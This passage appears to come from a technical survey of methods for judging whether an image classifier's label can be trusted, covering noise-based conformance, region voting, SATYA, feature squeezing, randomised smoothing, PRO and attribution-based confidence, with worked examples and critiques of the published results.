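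The improvement also disappeared on one of the hardest tests. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, energy alone had an AUROC of 79.2% and CORE had 77.4%. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute this to the similarity of the images, which makes the residuals point the same way in both datasets. Li and colleagues deny that uncertainty about the label measures foreignness, and a better reading of the output does not settle that question.

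## Trusting answers that hold nearby: random sampling and worst-case search

A network that labels a photograph "cat" should still label it "cat" after a few pixels change slightly. Neighbourhood tests use this stability as a sign that the label is sound. A label supported by many features should survive a small change, so one that doesn't probably depended on an accidental detail of that particular input. Softmax confidence can miss this dependence because it is computed from the network's output at a single point.

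The idea seems especially suited to adversarial inputs. Many attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so they stop just past the boundary between two classes, and most of the space around the altered image may still belong to the right class. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) base their defence on the premise that adversarial inputs lie close to a boundary.

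### Conformance and its sampling error

Conformance under random noise is the probability that a randomly changed copy of an input keeps its label. If $F(x)$ is the label of input $x$ and $\eta$ is a random change, then

$$c(x) = \Pr_{\eta}\big[F(x+\eta) = F(x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so a detector draws $n$ noisy copies, counts the $k$ that keep the label, and uses $\hat c = k/n$. The standard error of this estimate is

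$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat c\,(1-\hat c)}{n}}$$

If 85 of 100 copies agree, the estimate is 0.85 and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/100}$, or 0.036. With 100 samples, a threshold of 0.85 will accept an input whose true conformance is 0.80 about one time in eight by chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. A margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes $1.96^2 \times 0.1275/0.01^2$, or about 4,900 samples, each requiring a forward pass through the network. Identifying a label with a clear majority takes far fewer.

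Taking more samples does not help if the neighbourhood is the wrong size. Noise that is too weak leaves the label of every copy unchanged, even around an adversarial input, while noise that is too strong changes the labels for copies of ordinary images too.

### Voting over a region

Cao and Gong first tested a single handwritten 0 from MNIST. They altered it with the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, to make copies that the network classified as each of the other nine digits. They then sampled 10,000 random points around each image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. The network assigned the label "0" to almost all the points around the original and to most of the points around most of the altered copies, so those copies had a conformance below one half.

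A detector would flag such inputs for a person to check, but a self-driving car can't wait for that. Cao and Gong therefore replace the classifier's label with the majority vote of 1,000 neighbours from a region around the input. They enlarge the region in steps of 0.01 for as long as voting is at least as accurate as the ordinary classifier on unaltered validation images. This gave a maximum pixel change of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the test images stayed at 99.4% for MNIST and 90.1% for CIFAR-10.

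The table shows how often, in percent, several attacks produced the intended wrong label, first against the ordinary classifier and then against the vote.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest Euclidean distance | 100 → 0.2 | 100 → 2.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels | 100 → 19.1 | 100 → 6.3 |
| JSMA, which also changes few pixels | 100 → 53 | 100 → 78 |
| Gradient sign, many small steps | 99.9 → 0.1 | 100 → 29 |
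| Gradient sign, one step | 38 → 11 | 72 → 50 |

The vote worked best against the attacks that made the smallest changes. On MNIST, JSMA changed an average of 72 pixels, while the comparable Carlini–Wagner attack changed 19, and JSMA succeeded far more often against the vote. Cao and Gong suggest that a larger change moves the image further past the boundary, where fewer of its neighbours belong to the right class.

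These figures overstate how often the vote restored the right label, because an attack also counts as a failure if the vote gives a third class. When any wrong label counted as a success and the attacker had nine attempts per image, the first attack in the table succeeded on 19% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images. A version of the same attack that goes further past the boundary always obtained its chosen label, but it needed about 70% more noise on MNIST and twice as much on CIFAR-10, and it made some of the digits hard for a person to read.

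### A sequential test at the boundary

In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems* (University of Central Florida, 2020), Raj measured how much the size of the neighbourhood affects whether sampling recovers the right label. He altered ImageNet photographs with DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as approximately linear and takes the shortest step over the decision boundary. He then sampled points on spheres of various radii around each altered image and took the classifier's most common label. His method, SATYA, moves the centre of the sphere to a point on the boundary. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 altered images for which each approach recovered the right label on two networks.

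| Radius | CaffeNet, around the image | CaffeNet, around the boundary | GoogLeNet, around the image | GoogLeNet, around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 97.4 | 6.7 | 97.0 |
| 200 | 58.3 | 95.2 | 33.2 | 97.4 |
| 500 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 97.7 |
| 1,000 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| 5,000 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

A small sphere around the altered image lies entirely inside the region of the wrong label, while a very large one reaches into many other classes. Sampling around the boundary avoids the first problem, so the choice of radius matters less. SATYA proceeds as follows:

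1. Find the network's first and second choice of label for the input.
2. Follow the gradient toward the second label until the network switches to it, then use binary search to find the image where the two labels meet.
3. Sample images on a sphere around that boundary image and count how many receive the second label.
4. Stop as soon as the count is decisive, and return the label that won.

The stopping rule is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which decides after every sample whether to continue. It compares two hypotheses about the share of neighbours with the second label, $p_1 = 0.53$ and $p_0 = 0.47$. After $n$ samples, $s$ of them with the second label, it computes

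$$S = \log\frac{p_1^{\,s}(1-p_1)^{n-s}}{p_0^{\,s}(1-p_0)^{n-s}}$$

and stops when $S$ leaves a fixed interval around zero. Because 0.53 and 0.47 are equally far from one half, $S$ simplifies to about 0.12 times the second label's lead over all the others. With Raj's permitted error rate of one in a million, the limits are about ±13.8, so sampling ends when one side leads by 115. If all the neighbours agree, this takes 115 samples. If they split 60 to 40, it takes about 575 on average. After 2,000 samples without a decision, the majority wins.

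On 50,000 images altered by DeepFool, SATYA recovered the right label for 95.76% on CaffeNet and 97.43% on GoogLeNet. "Right" presumably means the label the network gave before the attack, since the networks labelled only 73.76% and 78.19% of the unaltered images correctly. On the unaltered images, SATYA lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for CaffeNet and by less than one point for GoogLeNet. Most images took less than four seconds, but the slowest altered ones took 22 seconds on one network and 27 on the other.

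Most of this success came from sampling, and moving to the boundary added little. On a set of 10,000 images, plain sampling at the best radius recovered 93.40% and 96.55% of the labels, compared with 95.52% and 97.69% for SATYA. SATYA considers only the top two labels. Raj explains that this suits DeepFool, which stops at the first wrong label and so leaves the right one in second place. If another attack pushes the right label to third place, SATYA can't recover it.

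SATYA's results also show that the right class usually takes up more of the space around the boundary than the wrong one. If the boundary were flat, a sphere centred on it would be divided equally between the two labels, and the test would do no better than chance.

### Comparing simplified copies

Feature squeezing replaces random neighbours with a few deliberately simplified copies. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), by Xu, Evans and Qi, starts from the observation that an image format allows far more distinct inputs than the task requires, which gives an attacker room to work. The detector removes some of this detail, runs the original and the simplified copy through the network, and compares the two softmax outputs:

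$$\text{score}(x) = \lVert p(x) - p(\text{squeeze}(x)) \rVert_1$$

If the original gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes and the copy gets 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. A score above a threshold marks the input as adversarial.

The two main simplifications are using fewer colour levels and smoothing each pixel with its neighbours. According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), they work well together because using fewer colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. For example, if an attack raises a black background pixel in an image of a digit from 0 to 0.3, a squeezer that allows only black and white rounds it back to 0.

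Feature squeezing needs only a few extra forward passes instead of hundreds of samples, and its score has no sampling error. *Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the original detector was 99.74% accurate on a test set of half unaltered images and half images altered by JSMA and another older attack. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attacks, accuracy was 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, according to *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017). The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds DeepFool to the attacks the method detects, but only when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does know can look for an image that keeps its wrong label after squeezing.

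### Measuring how the logits move

Counting labels ignores everything the noise does short of changing the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, therefore measure how the logits shift. For an input with label $y$ and each other class $z$, they take the difference $f_z(x) - f_y(x)$, called the log-odds, and average its change over many noisy copies:

$$g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)) - (f_z(x) - f_y(x))\big]$$

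Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues subtract each pair's mean change on the training images and divide by its standard deviation. They flag the input if the result for any class $z$ exceeds a threshold set to flag about 1% of unaltered images.

Suppose an attack makes a network label a photograph of a cat "dog", with a logit of 9 for dog and 6 for cat. Under noise the logits average 8 and 6.8. The label is still "dog", so conformance may be perfect, but the log-odds of cat against dog have risen from −3 to −1.2. If the same noise raises them only to −2.8 for a typical photograph of a dog, the rise for the altered image is unusually large. The class whose log-odds most exceed the typical rise also suggests the original label.

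The main attack in the experiments was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the sign of the gradient while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. Roth and colleagues used the smallest limit at which nearly every attack succeeded. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 99.1% of attacked images and 0.2% of unaltered ones. On five ImageNet networks, it flagged at least 99.6% of attacked images and at most 1.9% of unaltered ones. When they added a second classifier, trained on attacked images, to choose the original label, the Wide ResNet's accuracy under attack rose from 2.6% to 92.7%.

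Roth and colleagues compared these results with published figures for feature squeezing, which detected 55% of images attacked with PGD on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing detected all images attacked with a Carlini–Wagner method. The noise test, on a smaller network, detected 91.6% for this type of attack, with 4.8% false alarms. The methods thus have different weaknesses, though the networks also differed.

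Roth and colleagues found that natural images were slightly closer to the nearest boundary than attacked ones, with average distances of 0.27 and 0.37. This contradicts the premise that adversarial inputs are unusually close to a boundary, and they conclude that distance to the boundary cannot explain why their test works. Their explanation is that an attacked image lies in a narrow cone, with the original class around it in most directions, so random noise moves the logits toward that class. Noise added to a natural image moves the logits in no particular direction.

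They also found that noise raised the probability of the original class but never made it the largest, so voting would not generally have recovered the label. Voting had worked for Cao and Gong and for Raj, but mainly against attacks that stop as soon as they succeed. PGD can go further into the wrong region because it doesn't look for the smallest change, and there noise changes the logits but usually not the label.

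Roth and colleagues reported that the test still caught most attacks when the attacker knew about it, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that later attacks of this kind exposed flaws in the test.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

All of these tests depend on what particular attacks happen to do. Randomised smoothing uses the same noisy copies to prove a guarantee against every sufficiently small change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often under Gaussian noise:

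$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then the label of $g$ stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and a split of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64. A split of 99% to 1% raises it to 1.16.

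The proof considers the classifier most vulnerable to an attack. Changing the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among two-class classifiers that give label $A$ to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one whose share falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $\delta$ has length $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier keeps at least as large a share, so the result holds for any network. Cohen and colleagues also show that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

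ImageNet pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of length 1 could alter 1,000 of them by about 8 of the usual 255 levels each. The certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images that $g$ labels correctly with a guarantee that the label stays the same for any change up to the given radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
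| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$. The ordinary network $f$ may still change its label under a tiny perturbation, so a certificate for $g$ does not protect a system that uses the label from $f$. The network must also perform well under heavy noise, and accuracy falls as the noise increases.

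The certificate also depends on the number of samples, because $p_A$ has to be estimated from them. If all of 100 noisy copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. If all of 10,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ, so using 100 times as many copies only about doubles the certified distance.

The certified region is also limited in shape and size. Smoothing with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel certifies a ball, which allows the same amount of change in every direction. A visible sticker on an object can change an image by more than the ball's radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify regions of other shapes, as well as negative results about smoothing.

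A certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct, and this is its most important limit for someone deciding whether to trust the label. A classifier that calls every image "cat" has an infinite certified radius for every image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the same certification procedure to altered images that already have a wrong label, and measures an attack's strength by the radius within which the wrong label provably holds. A large certified radius therefore does not prove that an image has not been attacked.

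### Why random noise can miss a nearby boundary

The noise used in smoothing is far larger than the changes it certifies against. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of about 194, while the certified radii in the table are between 0.5 and 3. The noise can be this much larger because, in a space with many dimensions, very little of a random step lies along any one direction, including the direction that would change the network's answer soonest.

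Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ in $d$ dimensions. The step of length $L$ that changes the score most points along $w$ and changes it by $L\lVert w\rVert$. A random step of the same length changes it only by the part that happens to point along $w$. If $u$ is a random direction of length 1, the squares of its $d$ components add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$. The component along $w$ therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, and the random step changes the score by about

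$$\frac{L\,\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388, so the worst step moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random step of equal length. Raj cites the same $\sqrt d$ gap for linear classifiers as a reason to use sampling, since adversarial directions are rare among harmless ones. But their rarity also makes them nearly impossible to find by chance.

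Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is at a distance $D$ from an image, and the detector adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The probability that a noisy copy crosses the boundary is $\Phi(-D/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$:

| Distance to the boundary | Share of noisy copies that change label |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.13% |
| 1.0 | less than 1 in 10²³ |

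In the last row, an attacker could change the label with a perturbation of length just over 1, which may be too faint to see when spread over many pixels. A random test would show perfect conformance after any feasible number of samples. For a typical random step to reach the boundary, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a pixel, which would destroy the image.

Real networks are not linear, and results from Raj and from Roth and colleagues show that random noise can reveal an attack when the wrong label occupies only a narrow region. Random sampling can still miss the nearest other class, because it measures how much of the space around an input belongs to other classes, and the nearest one may occupy almost none of that space.

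Those experiments also used altered images of familiar classes, where noise could push the image back toward its original class. This can't happen with a photograph of a meerkat shown to a classifier of apes and bears, because the classifier has no meerkat class. The photograph's label may instead be unstable because training never made the network's output steady around such images.

### PRO: searching for the worst neighbour

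Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), the method of Chen and colleagues, relies on this reason and replaces random sampling with a search. It starts from a detection score $g$ with higher values for more familiar inputs, such as softmax confidence, and replaces it with the lowest score nearby:

$$g^\star(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

The condition under the minimum says that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The search takes $K$ steps against the gradient, the opposite of ODIN's direction:

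1. Compute and record the score of the current image.
2. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, $x_{t} = x_{t-1} - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla g(x_{t-1}))$.
3. After $K$ steps, return the lowest of the $K + 1$ recorded scores.

Suppose a normal image and a foreign one both have a confidence of 0.95. The search might find 0.94, 0.93 and 0.93 for the first, and 0.88, 0.79 and 0.84 for the second. Taking the lowest value for each gives scores of 0.93 and 0.79, which a threshold can now separate. The algorithm records every score because a step of fixed size can overshoot, as in the second image's rise from 0.79 to 0.84. Chen and colleagues found that large steps against the gradient raised the scores of many foreign images.

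The algorithm solves a slightly different problem from the one in the formula. It moves each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ at every step and never pulls it back, so after $K$ steps a pixel may have moved by $K\epsilon$. The distances are still small. For one CIFAR-10 version, Chen and colleagues give $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $K = 5$ as example settings, on a normalised pixel scale. They allow up to seven steps, so PRO needs several forward and backward passes per image, far fewer than the 1,000 forward passes of region voting.

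A gradient step is also more efficient than random sampling. To a first approximation, it lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. If these are all about equally large, the decrease is $\sqrt d$ times the typical effect of moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, a factor of 55 for a CIFAR image.

PRO can work only if the lowest nearby score falls further for foreign images than for normal ones. Chen and colleagues offer an argument for half of this. Adversarial training teaches a network to label training images correctly even after the worst small change. Suppose it keeps the average worst-case loss, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, below some number $\mathcal E$. By Jensen's inequality, the softmax confidence then satisfies

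$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, p_{\max}(x+\delta)\Big] > e^{-\mathcal E}$$

If the worst-case loss averages less than 0.5, the lowest nearby confidence averages more than 0.61 on normal images. The proof assumes that the true label has the largest probability, but the bound holds without this assumption because the largest probability is never smaller than the true label's.

The other half of the argument, that the score falls further for foreign images, has no proof. Chen and colleagues reason that foreign images play no part in training, so nothing trains the network to be stable around them. That makes a larger fall plausible, but the network could still be stable there by accident. For example, far enough along a ray, the softmax confidence of Hein and colleagues' ReLU networks is close to 1 and nearly flat, so a short search can barely lower it. The evidence for a larger fall is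 empirical. Chen and colleagues plotted the change in score after one gradient step and found larger shifts for foreign images, including on networks without adversarial training.

They applied PRO to several scores. The best results on CIFAR-10 came from PRO-GEN, which uses generalized entropy (GEN), a measure of how widely the softmax probabilities are spread. GEN adds up $p^\gamma(1-p)^\gamma$ over the largest probabilities, and a larger sum means a less familiar input. With $\gamma = 0.1$, even a probability of one in a million adds 0.25 to the sum, so GEN responds to small changes in the probabilities of unlikely classes, which barely affect softmax confidence.

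The table shows FPR95 (here the share of normal images that the detector flags), then AUROC, both in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The averages cover six foreign datasets. "Nearest neighbours" is a detector that measures an image's distance to the training images.

| Score | Default network, CIFAR-100 | Default network, average | Robust network, CIFAR-100 | Robust network, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
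| Softmax confidence | 53.08 / 87.19 | 37.21 / 89.83 | 44.92 / 89.42 | 32.85 / 91.63 |
| PRO with softmax confidence | 38.22 / 88.18 | 31.38 / 90.06 | 30.92 / 89.82 | 26.36 / 91.62 |
| GEN | 58.75 / 87.21 | 41.04 / 90.30 | 60.02 / 88.80 | 42.85 / 92.14 |
| PRO-GEN | 37.38 / 89.50 | 29.60 / 91.79 | 29.56 / 91.85 | 19.82 / 95.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 37.64 / 89.73 | 27.52 / 92.19 | 45.46 / 90.20 | 30.04 / 93.27 |

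PRO greatly reduced false alarms on CIFAR-100, the hardest of the six datasets for the default network, without using the training images that the nearest-neighbour detector requires. Even so, PRO-GEN must flag 37% of normal images on the default network, or 30% on the robust one, to catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images. AUROC improved much less, by one point for softmax confidence and about two for GEN on the default network. The search made softmax confidence worse on the default network when MNIST was the foreign data, raising its FPR95 from 23.64% to 28.73%.

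The result on the robust network is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Chen and colleagues describe the network as adversarially trained, but they chose it from models that lead a ranking for robustness to common corruptions. Doing well on corrupted images does not establish the worst-case bound that the proof requires. The result also comes from a single trained copy of the network. Of three other robust CIFAR-10 models, PRO made GEN worse on two, raising its average FPR95 from 21.42% to 23.91% and from 25.15% to 27.21%, and barely helped on the third, lowering it from 24.23% to 23.92%. The two models on which GEN got worse are ensembles of several networks, and most of the detectors performed about the same on them.

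Chen and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as the number of classes grows. On the default CIFAR-100 network, PRO barely changed GEN's near-OOD results, raising AUROC from 81.31% to 81.36% and making FPR95 slightly worse. On the default ImageNet network, it raised softmax confidence's near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 76.9% but lowered GEN's from 76.85% to 76.62%. Methods that modify the network's internal activations did best on ImageNet overall.

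Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the normal images. When they used the same perturbation size on networks with different numbers of classes, the scores of normal images hardly changed on CIFAR-10 but changed more as the number of classes increased. On ImageNet, many normal images kept their scores, but the scores of a notable share dropped considerably, so the search lowered the scores of both normal and out-of-distribution images.

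## Sampling guided by attributions: attribution-based confidence

PRO uses gradients to search for a neighbour that lowers the score. Jha and colleagues' attribution-based confidence (ABC) instead samples neighbours and counts their labels, using attributions to choose which features to change. Most pixels in a photograph have little effect on its label, so a test that changes pixels at random wastes most of its samples.

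Jha and colleagues wanted a confidence score for someone who has only a trained classifier. Calibration methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a function that turns logits into probabilities, need held-out labelled data. Ensembles need several trained networks, and other measures compare the input with the training data. A buyer of a classifier may have none of these, for privacy or security reasons. Attribution-based confidence (ABC) needs only the network and the input. If the score is low, a larger system that contains the network can override its decision.

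### The algorithm

ABC depends on attributions being concentrated in a few features. Jha and colleagues computed integrated gradients on ImageNet and found that a small share of the features had far higher attributions than the rest. They reason that changing a feature with a low attribution will probably leave the label unchanged, so the test can focus on the others. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper doubted that attributions are this concentrated for photographs. The reviewer wrote that attributions on MNIST are sparse because the background is black, but that those on ImageNet did not look sparse.

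The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the input $x$ through the network and record the label.
2. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of each feature $x_j$ to that label, against a baseline input such as an all-black image.
3. Give each feature the probability

$$P(x_j) = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_{k} |A_k/x_k|}$$

4. Make $S$ copies of the input, setting feature $x_j$ to its baseline value with probability $P(x_j)$.
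5. Run the copies through the network and return the share that keep the original label.

The fourth step could mean that a single feature, drawn with these probabilities, changes in each copy, or that each feature changes independently with its own probability. In both cases, one feature changes per copy on average, because the probabilities add up to 1.

With integrated gradients, the second step takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, and the fifth takes $S$ forward passes. Jha and colleagues do not give a value for $S$. Raj, a co-author, leaves out the absolute values when he repeats the algorithm in his thesis. The omission is probably a mistake, since ratios of 3 and −1 would then produce "probabilities" of 1.5 and −0.5.

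### Two classifiers with the same softmax confidence

Suppose two classifiers each take four features and compute a weighted sum. The first has weights (6, 1, 1, 1) and the second (3, 2, 2, 2). Both answer "cat" if the sum is at least 4. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1) both sums are 9. If the logit for "cat" is the sum and the logit for "not cat" is always 4, both classifiers have a softmax confidence of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%.

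With a baseline of zero, the attribution of each feature is its weight times its value, so $A_j/x_j$ is the weight. For the first classifier, ABC picks the first feature with probability 6/9 and each of the others with probability 1/9. Setting the first feature to zero reduces the sum to 3 and changes the label, while setting any other feature to zero leaves a sum of 8 and the same label. For the second classifier, setting any one feature to zero leaves a sum of 6 or 7, so the label never changes.

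| Weights | Softmax confidence | Conformance, feature chosen uniformly | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.993 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 |

ABC shows that the first classifier's answer depends on a single feature. If the features change independently instead, the scores are 1/3 and 0.95, so the conclusion is the same.

Jha and colleagues call this importance sampling, but the usual method of that name draws the interesting cases more often and then gives them less weight, which would restore the uniform result of 3/4. ABC deliberately leaves out the weights and so returns a lower number, which they describe as a conservative estimate of conformance.

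The estimate is not always conservative. With weights of (3, 3, 3, −4) and the same threshold and input, the sum is 5. Removing any feature with weight 3 lowers the sum to 2 and changes the label, while removing the fourth raises it to 9 and keeps the label. Choosing the feature to remove uniformly gives a conformance of 1/4, but ABC chooses the fourth feature with probability 4/13 and returns 0.31. Because the formula uses absolute values, ABC also tests features that count against the label, and removing those features strengthens the label.

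### The theorem behind the sampling rule

Jha and colleagues justify the ratio $A_j/x_j$ with a theorem, which says that it approximates the sensitivity of the output $F$ to feature $x_j$ near the input. With a baseline of zero, the integrated gradient is

$$A_j(x) = x_j\int_0^1 \partial_j F(\alpha x)\,d\alpha$$

By completeness, the attributions of $x$ add up to $F(x) - F(0)$, and those of a neighbour $x'$ add up to $F(x') - F(0)$. Subtracting one from the other removes the baseline:

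$$F(x') - F(x) = \sum_k \big(A_k(x') - A_k(x)\big)$$

If the neighbour differs only in $x_j$, and only slightly, the proof treats the right-hand side as the change in $A_j$ alone. The sensitivity is then $\partial A_j/\partial x_j$, which the product rule splits into two terms:

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial x_j} = \int_0^1 \partial_j F(\alpha x)\,d\alpha + x_j\int_0^1 \alpha\,\partial_j^2 F(\alpha x)\,d\alpha$$

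The first term is exactly $A_j/x_j$. The proof drops the second on the assumption that the linear part of the attribution dominates.

Another referee questioned this step, and the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ from the paper that introduced integrated gradients shows why. At $x = 2$ the attribution is 1, so the ratio of attribution to input is 1/2, but the function is flat there, so its true sensitivity is zero. The dropped term is −1/2, as large in magnitude as the term the proof keeps. Integrated gradients are meant to attribute importance to features even when their local gradient has vanished, so a theorem that equates them with local sensitivity contradicts their purpose.

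The proof also omits the effect of one feature on the attributions of others. For $F = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), the attribution of $x_1$ and the ratio are both 1/2, but the true slope is 1. The dropped term is zero here, so the missing half comes from the attribution of $x_2$, which also changes with $x_1$.

ABC can work without the theorem, as the referee also said, because it replaces a feature outright rather than changing it slightly. In the flat example, replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1, which equals the attribution.

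But the ratio $A_j/x_j$ is the wrong quantity if the size of the replacement matters, because setting $x_j$ to zero lowers the output by $A_j$, to a first approximation. Suppose a linear classifier has weights 6 and 3 and receives the input (0.1, 1). ABC chooses the first feature twice as often as the second, yet setting the first to zero lowers the output by only 0.6, compared with 3 for the second. Dividing by $x_j$ thus makes ABC choose dark pixels more often, even though setting them to zero hardly changes them.

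The ratio is 0/0 for a pixel that is already black. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are black, and Jha and colleagues give no rule for them. An obvious fix is to set their probability to zero, since replacing black with black does nothing. But ABC then cannot test evidence that consists of something missing. A 3 differs from an 8 by the gaps on its left side, and blackening pixels cannot fill them. The referee raised the same problem with the all-zero baseline and suggested averaging over several baselines.

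### The masking method that came before ABC

Jha, Jha and colleagues used attributions more bluntly in a workshop paper earlier in 2019, *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They ranked the pixels with positive attributions and blackened the top ones all at once, increasing the masked share until the label changed. They used that share as a measure of robustness. They hypothesized that an attack changes the label through a few pixels with high attributions, so the wrong label should change when those pixels are masked.

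The table gives the percentage of labels that changed after masking.

| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19 | 33 |
| Gradient sign, one step | 72 | 71–76 |
| PGD | 68 | 71 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53 | 97 |
| DeepFool | 67 | 95 |
| Banana patch | – | 99.7 |
| Toaster patch | – | 98.1 |
| Baseball patch | – | 99.2 |

Masking works best on patches. Most of the high attributions lay inside the patch, so masking them removed the cause of the wrong label. The banana and toaster patches covered a quarter of the image, and the baseball patch was a square of 50 by 50 pixels. Smaller patches were easier to detect because they concentrated the attributions more. Out of 1,000 photographs, the banana patch changed the label to "banana" in 347, the toaster patch succeeded in 376 and the baseball patch in 747. The percentages in the table refer only to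 these successes.

On ImageNet, masking also changed nearly all the labels produced by the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks, but a smaller share of those produced by the gradient-sign attacks. On MNIST, however, masking changed the Carlini–Wagner labels least often.

The main weakness is false alarms. A third of the normal ImageNet photographs changed label when 0.4% of their pixels were turned black, and 18% did at 0.1%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs carry a DeepFool attack and the detector flags every photograph whose label changes at 0.4%. It catches 95 of the attacked photographs but also flags about 3,270 normal ones, so fewer than 3% of the flagged photographs were attacked.

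The network may change some of its answers because a photograph with scattered black dots is unlike the training data, rather than because the dots hide evidence for the label. Blackening the same number of randomly chosen pixels would help separate these two effects.

The workshop paper also includes a theorem that a detector need only test the copy with all the selected pixels masked, because if any smaller mask changes the label, the full mask does too. The theorem is false for some very simple classifiers. Suppose the logit for "cat" is $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 1$ and the logit for "dog" is $3x_2 + 0.5$. On the input (1, 1) the logits are 5 and 3.5, so the label is "cat", and both features have positive attributions. Masking $x_1$ gives logits of 3 and 3.5, so the label becomes "dog". Masking both features gives 1 and 0.5, so the label is "cat" again. Masking lowers the logit of the predicted class,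 but it can lower another class's logit more. ABC avoids the theorem's assumption by sampling many partial masks instead of testing one full mask.

### What the ABC experiments found

Jha and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST and found that ABC was above 0.85 for 70% of the MNIST digits, 26% of the notMNIST letters and 19% of the FashionMNIST clothing images. A detector that rejected inputs below this threshold would therefore reject 30% of the digits and still accept those letters and clothes. Ordinary classifiers make very few mistakes on MNIST, so this one probably labeled most of the rejected digits correctly.

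Jha and colleagues plot the distribution of scores but do not report AUROC, which one of the referees had asked for. Their figures for a single threshold still put bounds on it. Since the ROC curve never falls, the AUROC for FashionMNIST must be at least $0.70 \times 0.81$, or 0.57, and at most $1 - 0.19 \times 0.30$, or 0.94. For notMNIST the range is 0.52 to 0.92. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline had reached 0.85 on notMNIST with a different network, which is inside that range, so the published numbers do not establish that ABC is better than the softmax baseline.

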